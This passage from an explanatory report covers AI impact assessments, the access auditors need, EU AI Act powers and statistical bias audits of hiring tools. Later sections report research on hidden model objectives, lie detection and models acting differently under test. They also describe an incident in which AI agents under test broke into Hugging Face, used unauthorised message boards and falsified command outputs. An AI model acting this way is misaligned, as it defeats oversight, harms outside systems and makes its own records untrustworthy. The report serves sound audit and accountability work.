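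Article 27 of the AI Act requires the assessment to cover how the deployer will use the system, for how long and how often; which people it is likely to affect; the specific risks of harm to them; how humans will oversee the system; and what the deployer will do if harm occurs. The article does not require the deployer to consult the people affected or to consider working without AI. In similar cases, the deployer may rely on the provider's existing assessment, which saves work but encourages copying. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, sets out key elements for a model template.

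After the assessment, the deployer must notify the market surveillance authority of the results on a form that the AI Office is to develop, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*. If a data protection assessment already covers some of what is required, the new assessment complements it. The software vendor Aona AI describes the form as still in development in its *AI Impact Assessment Template*, written after the EU postponed the high-risk duties.

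California's privacy agency requires businesses covered by the state's privacy act to carry out a risk assessment when, among other things, they use technology in place of human judgement for significant decisions such as hiring and lending. The logistics company would have to do one if the act covered it, because its recruiters never open a CV that scores 70 or less. The purpose of the assessment is to weigh benefits against risks, and the report must record whether the business will go ahead. The business must review the assessment at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change.

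An April 2025 memorandum from the US Office of Management and Budget requires federal agencies to assess high-impact AI, defined as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. The assessment must cover the system's purpose, data, likely effects and costs. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and an official must accept the remaining risk in writing. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements for a particular use.

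ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, is an international guidance standard on how to run and document an impact assessment. An organisation can follow it voluntarily, or a customer can write it into a contract. It has no requirements to certify against, so a supplier that advertises "ISO 42005 certification" should have to explain what the certificate covers.

| Scheme | Who assesses | When | Who sees the result | Status in December 2026 |
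|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Federal departments | Start of design, then before launch | The public | In force |
| EU, Article 27 | Public bodies, providers of public services, some banks and insurers | Before first use | Market surveillance authority; the public gets summaries from public bodies | Applies to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 |
| California | Businesses under the state privacy act | Before a new activity; by 31 December 2027 for those begun before 2026 | The agency: attested summary details from April 2028, full report on request | In force since 1 January 2026 |
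| US federal | Agencies using high-impact AI | Before deployment | The agency; no general duty to publish | Deadline for existing uses passed on 3 April 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Anyone who chooses to | Throughout the system's life | Whoever the organisation chooses | Published; voluntary |

Of these schemes, only Canada's normally lets outsiders read the assessment itself. Regulators elsewhere will usually have to request it, and they should ask for the drafts too.

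### Telling a real assessment from a form filled in afterwards

An impact assessment can include every required heading without having influenced the system. A project team that has already signed the contract and trained its staff has little reason to look for serious harms. The reviewer's job is to check whether the assessment could have changed the system.

| What to check | Signs of a real assessment | Signs of a form filled in afterwards |
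|---|---|---|
| Dates | A draft from before the purchase or build; a final version from before launch | A single version, written after launch or just before an inspection |
| Evidence | Named tests, datasets and documents that the reviewer can open | "We carried out thorough testing" |
| Rejected options | A serious alternative, with its cost and the reason for refusing it | Only the chosen product |
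| Consultation | Who took part, when, and what they objected to | "Stakeholders support the project" |
| Changes | Drafts that differ, and a change log that matches | The same design from first draft to launch |
| Decision | A named official who accepted stated risks on a stated date | No signature, or only the project manager's |

The quickest way to check an impact assessment is to look at its dates. The version history is better evidence of when it was written than the date on the cover, and the contents can also show that it was written late. If an assessment dated June 2024 describes a software release from January 2025, somebody wrote that part later. An organisation that admits it missed the deadline deserves more trust than one that backdates the file, since the late assessment may still lead to repairs.

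In Canada, departments complete the questionnaire twice, at the design stage and before launch, and many questions are worded differently for each stage. In the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), for example, a department first states whether it will consult the clients most affected, and later whether it did. Departments are only required to publish the second version, as their final results, so a reviewer should ask for the first and compare the two to see whether the department did what it said it would.

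Publication records also help reviewers check an assessment. The Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* shows that the assessment of Knockri, a staffing pilot at the Treasury Board Secretariat, was released on 28 February 2024 and that its record was last changed on 21 November 2024. A reviewer would check whether the release came before the pilot began. The later change might reflect a new risk or a corrected typo, and the reviewer would need the earlier file to tell which.

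A reviewer can check the evidence by tracing a few important answers to their sources. The first questions in the Government of Canada's *Complete the review checklist* are whether the documents support the answers and whether any discrepancy points to a different impact level. This order makes sense because a wrong level leads to the wrong set of duties. According to the government's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, a reviewer who finds that the assessment needs updating should pause the review until the department has dealt with the discrepancies.

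Rejected options and changes are the hardest parts of an assessment to invent, because they leave traces in other records. Suppose the benefits office writes that it first planned to investigate 400 claims a month and cut the number to 250 after a trial. The trial data, the investigators' rota and the tool's settings should all show the cut. If they show 250 from the beginning, the office probably made up the story. An assessment that records no changes may still be genuine, because a simple tool can be sound from the start, but the test results should then be good enough to explain why nothing changed.

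A real assessment can also become outdated. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* calls for an updated assessment after significant modifications. The reviewer should therefore compare the version number in the assessment with that of the system now in use.

### The organisation as judge of its own harms

Even an assessment done honestly and on time can leave out harms, because the organisation decides what counts as harm. Checking dates won't reveal this. The benefits office, for example, could define harm as a wrong decision on a payment. An investigation that finds nothing leaves the payment unchanged, so the assessment would omit the 2,300 people investigated for no reason, even though every figure in it could be correct.

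Canada's questionnaire leaves much to this kind of judgement. The department itself rates the effect on people's rights, dignity, health and economic interests, from "little to no impact" to "very high impact", and must explain each rating. The question about what would happen without the system lists only losses, such as higher costs or slower service, so a department that expects no loss has to choose "other". Etalab (2021), the French government's data office, observed that algorithmic impact assessments use many broad notions, such as well-being and fairness, that people can interpret differently. It listed working documents, training and multidisciplinary teams as possible remedies but still saw practical difficulties.

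An impact assessment can be deficient because it starts from a wrong assumption. In a 2020 British case, the Court of Appeal found fault with South Wales Police's data protection impact assessment for its live facial recognition cameras, because the force had wrongly assumed that its use of the cameras did not infringe the right to privacy. The court also held that the force had never done enough to satisfy itself that the software was free of racial or sex bias. A member of the public had to sue to establish these failings, after the cameras had already scanned large crowds.

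Peer review could catch such an assumption earlier. Under Canada's guide, reviewers should have at least five years' experience or an equivalent and should disclose conflicts of interest. The guide suggests allowing one to three months for the review and warns against departments reviewing each other's work. But the department chooses the reviewer and may pay them, and the reviewer need not repeat the department's tests. The department can also reject a recommendation if it gives its reasons, which it is encouraged but not required to publish.

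The larger gap is at Level I, which requires no peer review. The department's own answers determine the level, so a department that underrates its system enough to reach Level I also avoids the review that would have caught the error. Another set of *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, for an employment-insurance workload project, had a raw score of 30 under an older version of the assessment. That put the project at Level I, where the department also had no duty to notify clients. The score may well have been right, but the directive did not require an outside expert to check it. Random reviews of Level I assessments would close the gap at modest cost.

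Publishing an assessment lets people with different interests look for harms it missed. World Privacy Forum (2024) studied how the Canadian scheme works in practice. According to a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the researchers interviewed two members of the team that oversees the assessments and one immigration and refugee lawyer. The lawyer reads the published assessments to learn which systems the immigration agency uses and how they affect clients' cases. An assessment can therefore be useful to someone outside government, but three interviews are too few to tell how often that happens. People without a lawyer are unlikely to find the assessments. In the third review of its directive, the Government of Canada recommended requiring departments to publish assessments before launch, since objections are most useful while a department can still change the system.

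Sign-off by a regulator would be the strongest check, but none of the schemes above generally requires it. The EU authority receives a notification but does not have to approve anything. In Canada, the Deputy Head of the department that wants a Level III system approves it. Only Level IV systems go to the Treasury Board, which is outside the department but still part of the government. But requiring approval for every system would delay harmless ones, and a regulator that had approved a tool might be slow to find fault with it later.

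A regulator can deal with the problem of definition more cheaply by setting a minimum list of harms for each kind of system. For fraud detection, the list would include investigations that find nothing, wrongly stopped payments and the time people wait for a correction, each reported by group. The organisation could add harms to the list but not remove any. It would still produce the figures itself, so the regulator would need to check a sample of them against the case records.

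## The documents, data and model access an auditor needs

To check an organisation's public disclosures and impact assessment, a regulator needs material that the organisation has not shared. Some of it, such as a user manual, is easy to hand over. Companies will resist handing over other items, above all source code. It is better to start with the least intrusive evidence that can answer the question, because an auditor who demands everything at once may spend months arguing about the code while records that would have been enough go unread.

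### Nine kinds of evidence

The table uses the logistics company's hiring tool as its example. Recruiters open only CVs that score above 70, a threshold that 20% of men and 15% of women pass. The table lists the evidence from least to most intrusive for the company.

| Evidence | A question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Policies and technical documentation | Who may change the cut-off score? | Whether anyone follows the policy |
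| Logs | Which version scored this CV, and when did the cut-off change? | Why it changed |
| Outcome data by group | Did women pass less often than men? | What caused the difference |
| Query access | Does a different first name change the score? | How the tool treats CVs that nobody thought to test |
| Internal scores | Which factors lowered the score, and by how much? | Whether the factors stand in for sex |
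| Weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | Is this the model that the provider tested, and does it behave in ways that ordinary queries missed? | What the software around the model does |
| Source code | Does the file converter drop text from some CVs? | How recruiters use the scores |
| Staff interviews | Why did the manager raise the cut-off? | Whether the answer is true |
| Site visits | Do recruiters work as the manual describes? | What they do when nobody is watching |

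Outcome data takes the company an afternoon to produce, but it is more sensitive for the applicants than source code, because it contains details of 5,000 people and the code contains none. An auditor should therefore ask for the data without names and addresses, which aren't needed to calculate an impact ratio.

Interviews come late in the table because they take up staff time and can expose individuals to blame. But a short technical conversation at the start can keep the auditor from misreading the data. For example, an engineer might explain that "status 4" means "withdrawn by applicant", so that the auditor doesn't count several hundred people as rejected.

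### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a model and see its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the raw score behind a yes-or-no answer. White-box access covers all of the model's internals, including its weights and the intermediate calculations it makes for each input.

Suppose the hiring tool showed its users only "open" or "skip". An auditor with black-box access changes the name on a CV from Peter to Petra and gets "skip" both times. With the raw scores, the auditor might see the score fall from 69 to 58. That CV fails either way, but a stronger one would have passed as Peter's and failed as Petra's.

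These labels describe access to the model alone, not to the company's records of its decisions.

#### Why outputs may not be enough

Black-box tests cover only the inputs the auditor thinks of, and they seldom reveal why a system failed, which the provider needs to know to fix the fault. They also depend on the provider's honesty, because it can connect the auditor to a better-behaved version of the model or return the answer to a different question. Some general-purpose models can also recognise a test and may behave differently during it.

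*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reviews earlier evidence on how much access auditors need. In one exercise, researchers gave a language model a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. A team with the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only send queries did not. In another comparison, deception detectors that used a model's internals only slightly outperformed those that read its text. The case for deeper access is strongest where someone may be concealing information or the model's outputs may be deceptive.

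#### Companies' objections and some remedies

Companies resist giving auditors access mainly because it can reveal trade secrets, expose personal data and weaken security. The security objection applies even to black-box access. Goyal and colleagues note that people have used ordinary queries to reconstruct characteristics of a model, extract its training data, train cheaper imitations and get around its safeguards.

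A company can address most concerns about secrecy by having the auditor work in a secure room on its premises. The auditor reads the code and runs the model on a computer there, and takes away notes and results but no copies of the code or model. The computer must be powerful enough for the tests, and the auditor must be able to install their own software. Otherwise, the company controls what the auditor can discover. To protect personal data, the company can replace names with random identifiers and show the auditor the original records for a small sample. To control query access, it can give the auditor a named account, log its use and close it when the audit ends.

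Redaction also needs limits. A company allowed to redact anything it considers confidential can remove the audit's findings. Under a narrower rule, the company marks each passage it wants removed and gives a reason, such as an unrepaired security flaw. The auditor then replaces the passage with a general description and states whether any conclusion depends on the redacted text, and the regulator keeps the full version.

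### How access, data and computing power trade off

An auditor with full access may still have too few test cases or too little computing power, though arguments about audits usually concern access. Goyal and colleagues varied all three together. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as the auditor, and measured how well they did with different amounts of access, numbers of queries and probe sizes. Probe size, counted in parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns), represented computing power.

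The researchers started with access to the model's final answer. They then added the raw score or, for language models, a summary of the probabilities the model had given to its words. After that, they added the hidden layers, which are the intermediate stages of the calculation, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back towards the input.

| | Fairness gap | Manipulated answers | Lies by language models |
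|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Number of queries | 4–100 for each estimate | 1–1,400 for each classifier | 100–3,000 transcripts from each model |
| Probe size (parameters) | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| Measure | Mean absolute error (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) | AUROC |
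| Gain from more access | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | AUROC rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | First hidden layer adds 0.13; each further layer 0.01 or less |
| Gain from more queries | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 with probes of 10,000 parameters or more | Little beyond about 100 queries | 0.17 without hidden layers; 0.06 with them |
| Gain from a larger probe | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 | Little, except over the very smallest | At most 0.035 with 3,000 queries |

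Mean absolute error is the average distance between the probe's estimate and the true value. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen dishonest answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

#### Estimating a fairness gap

In the first task, the probe had to estimate the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. Each classifier took five numbers as input, one of which marked the person's group. The researchers trained some classifiers to treat the groups alike and others to treat them differently, so the gaps varied widely. They trained the probe on 1,155 classifiers and tested it on 253 others.

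More queries and a larger probe improved the estimate much more than access to the model's internals did. According to the researchers, this is because the gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs, so an auditor can estimate it from the outputs, and the main difficulty is collecting enough of them. With 100 queries and a large probe, the yes-or-no answers alone gave a fairly accurate estimate.

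An auditor needs enough application records to measure a difference in selection rates, and no amount of access to the model makes up for having too few. At the logistics company, the selection rates were 20% and 15%. If an auditor drew 50 men's and 50 women's applications at random, the standard error of the difference (its typical sampling error) would be about 7.6 percentage points, which is larger than the 5-point gap itself. With all 5,000 applications, the standard error falls to about 1.1 points.

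#### Detecting manipulated answers

The second task imitated a dishonest developer. The auditor sent one input, and the developer sometimes returned the model's response to a different input. The researchers made the substitution hard to spot by choosing the closest input that received the opposite verdict with about the same confidence. The probe had to judge whether the response was genuine using only that response and a single query.

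With only yes-or-no answers, the probe did no better than guessing, regardless of its size or number of queries. Adding the raw score raised the average AUROC by 0.08, and adding the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first layer added 0.05, probably because it is closest to the input and retains information that later layers have lost.

An average AUROC of about 0.69 still means many mistakes, though some of the probes in that average had very little data. The experiment also made the auditor's task easier, because the simulated developer supplied real internals from the wrong input and did not try to forge matching ones. Goyal and colleagues expect internals from several layers to be harder to fake than one answer, but they did not test forged internals. An auditor who runs the model in a secure room avoids much of this problem because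 the provider no longer reports the answers.

#### Detecting lies

For the third task, the researchers used existing transcripts from four openly available language models, Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen. In each transcript, a user asked whether a statement was true, and hidden instructions told the model either to be truthful or to deceive. The researchers counted a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise classified correctly. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions.

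Here, access to one hidden layer made up for having far fewer transcripts. The probes averaged 0.92 with one layer and only 100 transcripts, compared with 0.90 with no hidden layers and 3,000 transcripts. With one layer and 3,000 transcripts, they averaged 0.98. Using the reply text alone, the probes scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma, so an access rule based on tests of Gemma would leave an auditor of Mistral with too little access.

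The probes did far worse on kinds of lies that were absent from their training data. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The results for Llama and Mistral were close to chance on one kind, in which a model chooses a different answer because the user has expressed a harmful intention. Adding transcripts tended to make performance on new kinds of lies slightly worse, perhaps because the probes had learned details specific to the training examples. A regulator should not accept a lie detector's high score without knowing what kinds of lies it was tested on.

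#### How far the results carry

The first two tasks used tiny classifiers and artificial data, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to a real hiring tool, which reads whole documents and is surrounded by software and people that also affect the result. The third task used language models of realistic size, but it covered only one kind of audit question, and the lies were produced for a benchmark.

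The probes also had an advantage over auditors in the first two tasks, because the researchers trained them on more than a thousand similar models whose right answers were already known. A regulator usually has one hiring tool and doesn't know the right answers for it. The paper's contour plots show the best of 64 runs for each combination, chosen on the test data, so they overstate what an auditor with one attempt could expect. But a better-designed audit method might achieve more than the probes did with the same resources.

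The best use of resources depends on the question, and this is the finding most likely to hold elsewhere. A law that requires "grey-box access" for all audits would give an auditor of selection rates access they have little use for, and could still leave them short of records. A better law would specify, for each kind of audit, what the auditor can see, how many cases they can test and what computers they can use.

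### Powers to compel access in the EU

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had powers to compel providers of general-purpose models to cooperate. Under the first of these, *Article 91* of the AI Act, it may request the documentation that the Act already obliges a provider to keep, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider's lawyers may reply, but the provider remains responsible for what they write.

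The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself if the documents are insufficient or to investigate systemic risks, meaning dangers from the most capable models that could affect the EU as a whole. A warning from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the Office, can prompt such an investigation. The Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can then appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an API (an interface through which programs send queries) or other technical means, including source code. It must state the purpose of the request and the reasons for it.

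Both articles allow the AI Office to begin with a "structured dialogue", in which the provider explains its testing and safeguards before any formal request for access. The European Commission also calls its less formal technical discussions with providers a "first tool of choice". Talking first can prevent badly framed requests, but a provider could prolong the dialogue to delay a formal request, so the Office needs to set an end date.

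The practical rules for evaluations came into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. They cover technical access, the choice of experts and the protection of confidential information. The law firm CMS reported that the draft rules allowed the Commission to require model weights and access to the infrastructure that hosts a model. According to the *European legal update* (2026) from Sorainen, another law firm, access under the adopted rules covers APIs, source code and other technical means where necessary.

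These powers do not extend to an employer's application records. For high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Article 74* instead gives national market surveillance authorities full access, when their work requires it, to the provider's documentation and the data used to train, validate and test the system. They can obtain source code only if they need it to assess conformity and have exhausted tests based on the data and documents, or found them insufficient. The table of evidence also puts code near the end. These provisions will be of no use for hiring tools until December 2027 because, as the Council of the EU explains, no AI system legally counts as high-risk until the rules on classification apply.

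#### The first requests, August 2026

The Commission used Article 91 within a month. Reports of the date differ, partly because some give the day of an announcement. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, dates the first requests to Monday 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. That is consistent with Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which on Wednesday 26 August quoted Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, as saying that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. According to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), the Commission said on 1 September that it had sent requests to more than 30 companies.

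The Commission did not name the recipients of its information requests. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) quotes a spokesman who said they were in the United States, Europe and Asia. Virkkunen confirmed to Euractiv that they included some developers of the most advanced models. Other providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them, so companies that received none were not necessarily under less supervision.

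More than 30 companies had to answer questions about how they complied with copyright rules. They included developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal inquiries. Developers of advanced models also had to explain how they prevented people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitored models after release. Mätzler likewise reports additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk.

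The letters were titled "Simple request for information". If a company does not reply, the Commission can send a second request, and ignoring that one can lead to a fine. In May, Christoph (2026) had asked in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* whether the AI Office would make such requests routinely or only after a specific failure. The August requests did both to some extent. The copyright questions followed up on missing paperwork, and the security questions came weeks after several AI agents had broken into outside computer systems. By late November, the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

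### Negotiated access: the investigation at OpenAI

When nobody uses legal powers, outside investigators work on whatever terms the company accepts. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then let three outside researchers investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and the conditions they worked under. Wijk and Cotra are from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

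The parties agreed on seven questions, covering the models involved, the agents' instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration, and whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI had asked for the last question. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI also set the period covered, 26 June to 13 July, although agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. A regulator could therefore use the report to understand how the agents behaved during the attack, but not to judge whether the company had taken reasonable precautions.

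The researchers planned two days at OpenAI's offices and spent six, over three visits, mainly because of problems with the data. They first received about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the sample could not show what the other agents were doing. After the researchers raised the issue, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts selected by a simpler rule, meant to find every agent that had used the main message board during the attack. The researchers then revised their report substantially. They also picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for each one's origin in the transcripts, to estimate how much activity was missing. Any auditor who receives records selected by a company can run a similar check.

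The investigators could not query the main model involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. So the investigators could read what the agents had written but could not rerun the model with different instructions to find out what would have changed its behaviour. They had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to request each dataset, though they did speak in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

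The volume of records also limited the investigation. Many transcripts were several million tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), so the team had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which it described as often unreliable. OpenAI gave the team about $400,000 worth of free access to a model for this work and raised the team's processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. METR did not accept payment, but an investigation that depends on the company's computers is hard to continue if the company objects to its direction.

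OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the investigation. The private version of the report had more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version. The researchers paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. The report states at the front that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. Other audits would do well to include a similar statement.

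Wijk and colleagues also worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and this influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. Redaction rules do not remove this pressure, but an investigator appointed under Article 92 has less reason to worry about future invitations. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions and regard the exercise as an excellent precedent, and it was certainly a better source than a company's unaided account. Time was also short. METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident, including its causes in training, could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

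When an AI agent can act on the computer that records its work, an auditor needs a second record that the agent cannot alter. In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, agents had deliberately falsified command outputs. All the cases the researchers found were small tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

### A model information request for a hiring tool

The request below concerns the logistics company's tool. In December 2026, an EU data protection authority could base the request on Article 58 of the General Data Protection Regulation, under which it can order organisations to provide information and can obtain access to their premises and equipment. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties begin, a market surveillance authority could use Article 74 of that Act for tools subject to those duties.

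The covering letter should contain the details that Article 91 requires the Commission to give, even though that article does not apply here. The purpose might read: "To establish why a smaller share of women than of men passed the 70-point threshold in the year to 30 November 2026, and who controls changes to the tool." A purpose this specific helps the company find the right records and makes it harder to argue that the authority is searching for problems without a specific reason. Working days count from receipt of the letter unless the table gives another starting point.

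| No. | From | Material requested | Deadline | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both firms | Written confirmation that they have stopped deleting applications, scores, logs and old software versions | 2 working days | Preserving evidence |
| 2 | Both firms | Contract, user manual, technical documentation, and every draft of any impact assessment; name and version of any general-purpose model inside the tool | 10 working days | Who is responsible, and what harm they expected |
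| 3 | Employer | Every change to the cut-off score or settings, with date, reason and approver | 10 working days | Control over changes |
| 4 | Employer | One row per application: random identifier, date, job, recorded sex, tool version, score, cut-off in force, whether a recruiter opened the CV, and final result | 15 working days | Selection rates and impact ratio |
| 5 | Employer | Original CV and the text the tool extracted from it, for 200 applications that the authority picks from item 4 | 5 working days after selection | Whether the file converter lost text |
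| 6 | Provider | A test account running the same version as the employer's, with capacity for 4,000 CVs | 15 working days | Controlled tests |
| 7 | Provider | The part-scores behind each total for the CVs tested under item 6 | 5 working days after a further letter | Which factors cause a difference |
| 8 | Provider | Supervised access to the weights and code in a secure room, on a computer that can run the tool | Only if items 4 to 7 leave the cause unexplained | Faults that testing cannot locate |
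| 9 | Both firms | Interviews with the manager who sets the cut-off, two recruiters and the engineer responsible for the converter; a visit to watch recruiters use the tool | After the authority has read items 2 to 4 | Actual practice |

The letter should also explain how to answer. For each item, a named manager must state either that the response is complete or that the material does not exist, and why. The firms can mark particular passages as confidential, with a reason for each, but cannot withhold a whole document on that ground. If the employer never recorded applicants' sex, it should report this within five days so that the authority can look for another way to get the data, such as a voluntary survey of applicants.

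When item 4 arrives, the authority should check the number of rows against the 5,000 applications recorded by the company's recruitment website before it calculates anything. Suppose the file has only 4,700 rows, and the missing 300 are all for women whose CVs fell below the cut-off. The file would then show 300 successful women out of 1,700, or 17.6%, and the impact ratio would be 0.88 instead of 0.75.

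## Testing a deployed system, step by step

Once the application records are complete, the auditor can test the hiring tool. The auditor first turns the legal duty into a measurable claim, settles which version of the system to test, chooses a metric and a threshold, and draws a sample. The auditor then runs the test, states the uncertainty of the result, obtains the auditee's response and writes the report. New York City's Local Law 144 is a useful example because it specifies some of these steps in detail and leaves others almost entirely to the auditor.

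### New York City's bias audit

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software that scores, classifies or makes recommendations about job applicants or employees up for promotion. Under the law and its rules, an employer needs an audit only if it relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a person's conclusion. An employer that gives the score and an interview equal weight is therefore exempt.

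If the tool selects people, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio. If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample. Either way, the auditor makes separate calculations for the sexes, for seven racial and ethnic groups, and for the 14 combinations of sex and race. The auditor may leave out the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must still report its size and rate. The audit must also state how many people had no recorded sex or race.

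The rules include a worked example with 2,571 applicants. The tool selects 48% of men and 47% of women, a ratio of 0.979, and the lowest ratio for any racial group is 0.84. Ratios fall below 0.80 only in the groups that combine sex and race, where the ratio for Native American or Alaska Native women is 0.789. Only 17 of these women apply and the tool selects seven, so one more selection would raise the ratio to 0.90.

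The data should come from real use of the tool, and several employers may pool their records. An employer that already uses the tool can rely on a pooled audit only if it contributed its own records. If there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data. The employer must publish the rates, ratios and group sizes and explain where the data came from. It must also give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice before using the tool.

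The city took its categories from the EEO-1, a form on which larger American employers report their workers' race and sex to the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). In July the EEOC (2026) proposed abolishing the form, and in December its commissioners voted two to one to end the data collection (Hsu, 2026, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*). The city should now write the categories into its own rules.

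### Claim, version, metric and sample

Suppose a hotel group in New York receives applications from 500 men and 500 women, and its tool selects 150 of the men and 110 of the women for interview. An auditor could test the claim that "in the year to 30 November 2026, version 4.1 of the tool selected women at no less than 0.80 times the rate for men", but could not directly test the statement that "the hotel group does not discriminate".

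An audit can use other criteria besides selection rates. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) turns Local Law 144 into criteria for disparate impact (different results for different groups), governance and risk assessment. It treats governance and risk assessment as prerequisites for a rigorous analysis of disparate impact.

The auditor should write down the claim before seeing any results. As *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out, the city's rules leave the auditor to decide how to gain access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection also lets employers limit the data to one period or region, and its *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) says only that the audit should explain why. An employer could therefore try several periods and publish the results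 for the one with the best ratio.

Fixing the version means recording the software release, the cut-off score, the settings for each job and the name of any general-purpose model inside the tool. If the provider released an update in June, the auditor should analyse applications from before and after the update separately. Local Law 144 does not require a version number. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 116 bias audits published between July 2023 and November 2024. When a tool's ratios changed from one year to the next, they often could not tell whether the provider had changed the tool.

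The metric should match the employer's decision, and one based on the median score often doesn't. The logistics company's tool passes 20% of men and 15% of women at its cut-off of 70, a ratio of 0.75. The city's formula for scoring tools instead compares the shares of men and women who score above the median. If those shares are 51% and 48.5%, the ratio is 0.95. Gerchick and colleagues recommend reporting disparities across the whole range of scores.

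The usual threshold of 0.80 comes from federal guidelines of 1978. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), enforcement agencies will generally regard a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller difference may still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if the numbers are small. The EEOC plans to withdraw these guidelines, and the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) gives January 2027 as the effective date. Employers would remain liable for disparate impact because that liability comes from Title VII. An auditor can still use 0.80 but should present it as a chosen criterion, not the legal limit.

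The sample should include every application if possible. If the auditor has to draw a sample, the number needed in each group depends on the size of the gap that the audit should be able to detect. For true selection rates p₁ and p₂ with an average of p̄,

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so an auditor would wrongly report a difference in 5% of samples if the true rates were equal. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 30% and 22%, the formula gives about 470 people per group. Halving the gap, to 30% and 26%, roughly quadruples the number needed to 1,970 per group.

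### The test and its uncertainty

The hotel group's impact ratio is 0.22 / 0.30 = 0.73, which is below 0.80. To find out whether chance could easily explain the gap, the auditor divides it by its standard error:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p̄(1 − p̄)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)).

A z-statistic above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. The same difference between two rates can be significant in a large sample but not in a small one.

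| | 50 men, 50 women | 500 men, 500 women |
|---|---|---|
| Selected | 15 men, 11 women | 150 men, 110 women |
| Impact ratio | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| z | 0.9 | 2.9 |
| Chance of a gap this large if the true rates are equal | 36% | 0.4% |
| 95% interval for the ratio | 0.37 to 1.44 | 0.59 to 0.91 |

With 50 people per group, an auditor would detect a true gap of this size only about 15% of the time, so the sample is too small to tell whether the gap is real.

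The interval in the last row comes from multiplying and dividing the ratio by

exp(1.96 × √((1 − p₁)/(n₁p₁) + (1 − p₂)/(n₂p₂))).

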